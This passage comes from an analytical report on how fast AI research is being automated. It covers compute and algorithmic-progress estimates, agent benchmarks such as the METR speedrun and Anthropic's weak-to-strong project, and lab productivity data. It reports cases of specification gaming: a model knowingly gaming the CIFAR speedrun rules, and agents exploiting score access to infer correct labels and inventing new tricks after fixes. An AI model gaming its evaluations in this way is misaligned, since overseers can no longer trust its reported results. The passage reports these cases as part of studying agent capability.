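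Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all of this to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total gain.

| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
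| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

The 2024 study led by Ho found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues found. Better data or smaller innovations that they left out could explain the difference.

If two changes explain 88% of the gain, part of what looked like a steady series of new discoveries was the growing benefit of two old ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that this mistake arises when an analyst compares each year's models with the same old algorithm, sees the gap widen, and attributes the widening to further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a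 year, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and a small error in an exponent would change it greatly. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises an earlier version, which extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ operations and attributed 91% of the gain to the same two changes. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

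Growth in training compute can't explain all progress either. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Gundlach and colleagues' study covers innovations only up to 2023. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a graph from OpenAI that shows much faster improvement in pretraining over the past year or so, but the graph plots only error over time, so it doesn't show whether compute, data or algorithms caused the improvement.

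### What researchers with small budgets miss

A team that trains small models gains much less from other people's discoveries. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from algorithms of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Cheaper chips may therefore have mattered more to such a team than a decade of published research.

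Small computing budgets also make important discoveries harder, because a team that can run only small tests would discard a change that helps only at 10²² operations. Many other ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5.

What counts as a small budget changes quickly. Denain and Wu's conversion implies that a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations takes about 14,000 chip-hours and costs less than $30,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A university group could afford one such run, but comparing how two designs scale takes many runs at different sizes. The largest models now use thousands of times more compute than a run of this size.

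This also affects estimates of the return to research, which usually attribute all algorithmic progress to research effort. If some of it came from larger training runs, the same research effort would have achieved less with a fixed supply of chips. Epoch AI thinks this makes an explosion less likely, although its higher estimate of the speed of progress makes one more likely.

### If compute grows more slowly

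*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the dependence of progress on compute to forecast AI capability. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially over roughly the same period.

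Their model starts from the assumption that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If g stands for a growth rate, then

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A).

For algorithmic progress they use the Jones equation, with experiment compute E in place of research labour. Steady growth again requires that λg_E = βg_A, so algorithmic progress settles at g_A = (λ/β)g_E. If experiment compute and training compute both grow at the same rate g, the result is

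g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g.

Since the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, γ, the ratio of the two growth rates, must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, a value from Ho and Whitfill. With these values, the growth rate of the horizon is about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute quadruples each year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months, close to the historical trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

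The key assumption is that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. This rules out a software explosion, because extra AI labour could not speed up the search for better algorithms. The steady historical trends don't test the assumption, since they would look the same if growing research teams had produced the better algorithms. At the opposite extreme, where algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, whose number continues to grow, the slowdown was about 45% instead of 50%.

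They did test whether γ is constant, using the Llama 3.1 family and the Qwen 2.5 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The slopes were similar in the two families. For most of these models, they estimated the horizon from other benchmarks. They consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. They also used their model to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

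The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend had continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late, while one due in 2032 arrives four years late. The delays also grow if extra compute becomes less useful over time. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. All these dates depend on a slowdown that has not yet had time to happen, and OpenAI may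 revise its spending plans before 2028.

### A six-week delay to one training run

A short delay to a single model is a very different case. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

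The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's simulation slightly understates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than the delay mainly because Anthropic's staff can continue their research, running experiments and using existing models as agents.

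A run that starts later can also use what researchers discover in the meantime. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) similarly notes that long training runs miss the improvements found while they are under way. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, six weeks of algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6^(6/52), or about 1.23. A run delayed by six weeks would therefore start with the equivalent of about 23% more training compute.

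Delays that also slow the research have much larger effects in the same simulation. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout a period of rapid acceleration, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait.

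Both delays are more than twice as long as the wait that causes them, because the wait applies to every new model and so slows each turn of the feedback loop. The pretraining delay happens only once. Each wait still has a limited effect, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures are medians from simulations whose results vary very widely, and they depend on assumptions about how much AI agents speed up research.

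## Controlled tests of AI agents doing machine-learning experiments

Controlled tests can measure part of the speedup that the simulations have to assume. A tester gives an agent a research task, a budget and a score to improve, and compares its results with people's. Most of these tests use models small enough to train in minutes or hours, because an agent may make hundreds of attempts.

### A research cycle that takes five minutes

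In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run the research cycle on a single GPU. It has three important files. One prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not touch it. Another contains the model and its training code, about 630 lines, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's instructions in plain English. Data Science Dojo describes the loop:

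1. The agent reads the instructions and the training code.
2. It decides on a change, such as a different learning rate, and edits the code.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the score, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
5. If the score improved, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

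*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. At that pace, training takes up nearly the whole cycle and the agent's own work takes almost no time, so a quicker agent would hardly shorten it. A faster chip would process more data in each experiment but wouldn't increase the number of experiments.

Many attempts fail. VentureBeat describes one user's overnight run on a Mac Mini in which 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed. But *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the successful changes together cut the time needed to train nanochat to GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One improvement came from regularising a group of weights, which keeps them from growing too large and which the human developers had forgotten to do. There is no comparison with a person working on the same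 budget, so the 11% shows that an agent can find improvements but not whether it is better at this than a person.

### Making training code run faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. For comparison, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

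The comparison covers only one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a month. *When AI builds itself* also gives no compute budget for either side. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training and considers the comparison between models more informative. By that measure, the models improved very greatly in eleven months.

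Agents gain much less when people have already optimised the code. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which AI models tried to beat the 1.98-second record for training a model to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Each had a budget of 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record. Claude Fable reached 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement, by shrinking the images. It also gamed the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work to find out which gains were real.

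### At what budget do people do better?

An agent that outperforms a person over an afternoon may do worse than that person over a month. METR (2026) proposes measuring this crossover with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person for the same spending only when the budget is below this horizon.

The measure assumes that agents find easy improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas sooner than people do. Running the same agent again wouldn't help much, because it would mostly find the same improvements. If agents no longer run out of ideas before people do, the curves for agents and people may never cross, which would leave the horizon undefined. METR notes that reaching this point across all frontier research would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

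METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error on eight H100s as quickly as possible. Contributors invented the Muon optimizer there, and between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors. Six of their records took about 142 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every recent record, and raised these estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. Its final estimate was 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure leaves out the earlier research behind some of the ideas, so the true cost is probably higher.

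METR ran six models as agents for up to five days each, with 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 for both the model's own inference and its experiments. The agents started from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Because training times vary from run to run, METR repeated each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when repeated, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

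These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's horizon varies more than a hundredfold between rows, but the improvement it found is the same in all of them. The improvement is therefore the more reliable result, and it is small compared with the gains made over the contest's history. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

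Some of the agents' gains would also be of little use to the project. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's worth adopting. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. A few were tricks that worked only because the agent knew the exact error level it had to reach.

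The agents relied more on compute than the human contributors did. Experiments took 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, so an agent that used its whole budget spent $7,000 to $9,000 on GPU time. The two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time for all their records, 25 between them. METR left this out of the human cost because it was so small compared with the cost of their labour. One of the contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents tried far more variants but found less. METR attributes part of their expense to its own setup, which gave them constant access to all 32 GPUs, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have led to larger improvements.

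A training run in the speedrun takes under two minutes, so testing an idea costs little. Where each test costs thousands of dollars, trying hundreds of variants would be much less attractive, and good judgement about which ideas to test would matter more.

The results are also dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR didn't include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has since tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a cheaper version of the speedrun. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model quotes METR's finding that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thinks Anthropic may have trained its models specifically for this kind of task, in which case the speedrun would overstate their general research ability.

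### An open research problem

An agent asked to speed up code has an obvious place to start. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of agents on a more open question, whether a weak model can teach a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. The student had to learn from the teacher's often mistaken labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

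(S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the teacher's accuracy, C is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and S is its accuracy when it learns from the teacher. If the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The copies generated ideas, ran the experiments, and shared results and code with one another. Compute and model use cost about $18,000.

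The agents' budget was probably similar to the value of the researchers' time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. But the tasks differed somewhat. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' versions. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test data.

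Some agents abused their access to the scores. They worked out correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. On a related coding task, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program instead. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to prevent them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

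To test whether the discoveries worked beyond the original data, the team applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had recovered 78% of the original gap and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, and they tried only one, so this is weak evidence that such discoveries can't transfer. Still, it means that the 97% is a poor guide to how much the agents would speed up work on production models.

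The team also tested how well agents work in parallel. In the main experiment, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers did. The exponent λ in the Jones equation represents this duplicated effort. Copies of one model may duplicate more work than a team of people does, but here a short instruction to each agent avoided much of the loss.

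The project was possible because each training run took less than two hours. The problem also had a single numerical score, and Anthropic says it chose this problem because it was unusually easy to automate.

### Choosing the next step

In most research, ideas can't be scored before they are tested, and someone has to decide which tests are worth the compute. Anthropic examined such decisions using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step, without running any experiments. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

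Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher did badly, so these results aren't evidence that the models have better judgement than researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

The model's win rates of 64% on the first set and 20% on the second give a rough estimate of how it would do across all decisions. If a share q of decisions are like those in the first set and the rest are like those in the second, the model wins 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of the comparisons, which is more than half only if q is above 68%. Replacing all of researchers' choices with the model's would therefore make things worse on average unless researchers go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. A researcher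 who asked for a suggestion and could recognise a good one might still benefit, because the model often has a better idea when the researcher is about to make a mistake.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is evidence that models are getting better at this, but the test covers only single steps. A wrong step may waste a few minutes or a week of cluster time, and both count the same in the score.

Judgement is also a relative weakness in other tests. Mythos 5.1 was below expert level on a set of conceptual arguments and on Sunlight, a METR task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR suspects that much of AI research offers sparser and more expensive feedback than such tests usually do. Anthropic has stopped using many of its older automated research tests because recent models beat the best human results. In a newer one, CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's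 code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

### People working with AI

Tests of agents working alone give little evidence of how much they help a researcher who uses them. METR ran randomised trials with software developers to measure the effect of AI help directly. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, so a difference in working time should come from the AI and not from the choice of task.

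In the first trial, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers slower. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a material speedup from more recent models, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

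A trial understates the time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up the most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them. It would save 2.5 hours out of ten, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of those five out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks take six hours with AI instead of seven, and the measured saving is only 14%.

Developers now also run several agents at once. If three tasks take two hours each but run side by side, the developer finishes all three in two hours. A trial that records the time per task misses most of that gain. METR is therefore changing its trials and looking at alternatives, such as estimating time saved from records of agents' work.

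The slowdown is best read as a finding about the tools of early 2025. It also occurred in ordinary software work, where developers rarely wait days for a training run. METR says comparing researchers with and without AI help on a problem like the speedrun would be very informative, though hard to organise.

### Varying the compute

None of these tests measures how much faster research would go with more chips. To find out, an experimenter could give similar researchers, or copies of the same agent, different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed such a test in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with compute budgets assigned to researchers at random. Random assignment matters because AI companies usually hire people and buy chips at the same time, and may give the most compute to their best teams, so records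 of past spending can't easily isolate the effect of compute.

They also suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If most of them work well there too, compute is a weaker bottleneck. A third kind of experiment would hold the algorithms fixed and change the training data, or the reverse, to find out how much past progress came from better data. If much of it did, a software explosion would be less likely.

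A test that adds compute, like one that adds labour, must add a lot of it to reveal the value of r in the constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights, four times the compute makes research 2 times as fast if r is close to 0 and 1.8 times as fast if r is −0.4. With 100 times the compute, research is predicted to be 10 times as fast in the first case and 3.9 times as fast in the second. Agents are more practical subjects than people for such a test because every copy can start with the same knowledge and code, and an experimenter can repeat each condition many times.

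METR made an informal comparison of this kind while preparing its speedrun test. It first gave each agent eight H100s, then provided 32, along with tools for running several experiments at once. The agents waited less, used up their inference budget about twice as fast, and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. METR calls these observations anecdotal. Because the chips and tools changed together, their effects can't be separated, and METR doesn't report how much the change improved the final training times.

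Even a careful experiment on the speedrun would answer the question only for very small models. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. If so, a test with small models would understate the value of compute. Ho and Whitfill accept that testing innovations at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. A commenter on the forum version doubts that new experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what keeps AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its difficulty learning on the job.

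AI companies could run a more realistic test by giving randomly chosen teams extra chips for a few months. They would have to agree beforehand on how to value each team's discoveries, and wait long enough to see which ones still worked in larger models.

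## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research cycles

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some records of how their own staff use agents. These records cover real work on leading models, which a small contest like the speedrun can't reproduce, but they lack the controls of a test. OpenAI reported its figures in September 2026 and updated them in November. Anthropic published data on code and productivity up to May 2026, and in September it added an index of how much of its research Claude carries out.

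### Agent use at OpenAI

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and a member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* adds that the agents' output for a typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December. In its November update, OpenAI reported a median of $2,400 a day for October and a 90th percentile of $23,000.

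These are the prices a customer would pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. At METR's rate of $150 an hour for human work, the median researcher's agents cost about twice as much per day as the researcher.

OpenAI also measures how long the agents run, and counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Until June 2026, the total was below the hours staff worked. By mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of running time spread over several agents at once, so it doesn't mean one agent did three days of a person's research. The Russian site iXBT gives later figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and by mid-October more than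 two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

Running time is a poor measure of finished work. An hour an agent spends on a fix that fails adds as much to the total as an hour spent on one that works. If a new model did the same tasks in half the time, the total would fall.

### More experiments, and more compute to run them

In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began tracking the number in January 2025. The number rose as researchers made more use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over this period. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending in 2026 is nearly four times what it was in 2025.

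Suppose 100 people run 1,000 experiments a month and keep all their chips busy. If the company doubles the chips and the experiments stay the same size, they can run 2,000 a month without agents, as long as they have time to prepare the extra experiments. If they don't have time, agents may allow them to use the new chips, and the increase would then require both. OpenAI's record is consistent with both cases because its agent use and compute grew together.

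The extra experiments may also be worth less than the earlier ones. When agents make experiments almost effortless to start, researchers will start some they would once have skipped.

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using Epoch AI's list of research tasks to see what researchers delegate. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure remained the largest, while technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens.

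As technical help has grown, OpenAI's staff have also changed how they solve problems. Fewer researchers now post questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This may directly shorten the research cycle, because a researcher whose run crashes in the evening no longer has to wait for a colleague. However, OpenAI counted posts in the channel, which is only indirect evidence about waiting times.

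### Which tasks the agents finish

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at a task and to estimate how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to the November update, the share of tasks that agents finish on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

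Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a task takes a researcher three hours, and that giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 hours, or about 2.8 hours, which saves only 6%. At 46% it takes about 2.1 hours, which saves 29%. Doubling the success rate makes the saving more than four times as large, because at 23% the half hour of instructing and checking uses up most of the time the agent saves.

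Success depends heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Share that agents finish on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. With three monitoring tasks for each serving-code task, it would be about 66%, even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI warns that such shifts in the mix of tasks may have affected its figures. The shifts could also have hidden some improvement, if researchers gave better agents harder tasks.

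The classifier may also miss failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have failed more often than those it counted.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company's data to estimate that the longest task agents can finish 80% of the time is about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's time horizon imply a length 33 times greater. Some of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, which can be up to ten times as long as it takes an expert who knows the code. Naam thinks the rest arises because real research is messier than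 benchmarks. An agent that succeeds well under 80% of the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot.

### What OpenAI's staff would give up

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount.

Ho and Whitfill's formula, F = L^(1−ε)K^ε, can turn these answers into a rough estimate of the agents' value. If both trades are worth the same, losing 40% of the staff must reduce research effort as much as losing 30% of the compute:

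0.6^(1−ε) = 0.7^ε.

This gives a compute elasticity ε of about 0.59, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 2/3. Either loss would then reduce research effort by about 19%, so having the agents raises it by about 23%. The estimate is based on 101 people's guesses about a three-month period, and a team may find it easier to postpone experiments for three months than to give up the chips permanently.

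Staff also reported that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Researchers generally believed they were better than agents at choosing promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

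OpenAI concluded in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### When OpenAI restricted one class of models

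Events in the summer of 2026 gave an unusual view of how quickly an AI company can move compute from one use to another. On 20 July, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for reinforcement learning, then restored it with extra restrictions. Compute for this kind of training fell sharply while teams changed their workflows. On 7 August, the company further restricted its new Astra models, allowing researchers to run them only in more secure environments.

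The August change resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event alters one condition and leaves the others much the same. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The other models therefore had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra-class models before the change. The table shows the result per 100 chips in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed.

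| | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

About 13 of the 15 chips that Astra lost were matched by gains elsewhere, so almost none of the total was left unassigned. OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict some work, its compute will shift to other research. A rule that limits one class of models may therefore do little to reduce a company's total research compute.

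This was an easy case, because the chips moved between similar jobs. A company would find it harder to move chips from customers to research, or to gather scattered chips into a single cluster for a final training run.

The timing also weakens the evidence. Work on other models may still have been recovering from the July shutdown, in which case some of the 17.2% increase would have happened without the August restrictions. Astra's allocation had already fallen, and most of its experiments between 20 July and 6 August were tests of the new safety and security measures. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers reported finding other uses for the compute.

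The allocation figures also don't measure research output. Researchers presumably had reasons for using Astra before the restriction, so the replacement experiments were probably less valuable to them. If every chip had been equally useful at first and the 13 that moved became half as useful, research output would have fallen by about 9%, while total allocation fell by 2%. The loss would be larger if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, since experiments on other models can't replace those, and smaller if cheaper models gave the same answers.

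### Code and productivity at Anthropic

Anthropic has a longer record of how much code its engineers merge into its shared codebase. The amount per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code.

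Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code also comes from work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. This didn't save Anthropic four years of work, since no one had planned to spend that time on the fixes.

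Faster coding has also moved the bottleneck to code review. If each change takes an hour to review, an engineer who goes from merging one change a day to eight would take up a colleague's whole working day. Anthropic now has Claude review every change as well. In a test on past claude.ai incidents, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them, so it can't yet replace human reviewers.

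Anthropic's measure of task success rose faster than OpenAI's. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without corrections. In one such task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would have taken a person two to three days. The 76% is not comparable with OpenAI's 35% and 46%, because the companies sort tasks differently and their staff may delegate different work.

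In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. The limit on which projects to count should exclude work like the 800 fixes, but respondents may not have applied it carefully. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

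The answers from OpenAI's staff suggest a much smaller effect. If a team with agents could lose 40% of its people and still do as much as the full team without agents, each person produces about 1.7 times as much with agents. A fourfold gain would mean the team could lose 75%. The surveys asked different questions at different companies, but OpenAI's came later, when agents were more capable, which makes the fourfold figure harder to believe.

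### From a more productive researcher to faster progress

A correct estimate of people's productivity would still not show how much faster research advances. Anthropic has written that doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as an uplift of about 40-fold, which it considers much too high if uplift means that every person works that many times faster. It guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eightfold.

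If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, each view implies a value for that power, which is called the elasticity of progress with respect to labour.

| Speedup of staff needed to double progress | Implied elasticity | Rate of progress if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it) | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
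| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

The middle value matches the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill give to labour. If the fourfold poll result is right, progress should therefore be between 30% and 80% faster. Redwood Research doubts the poll result, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

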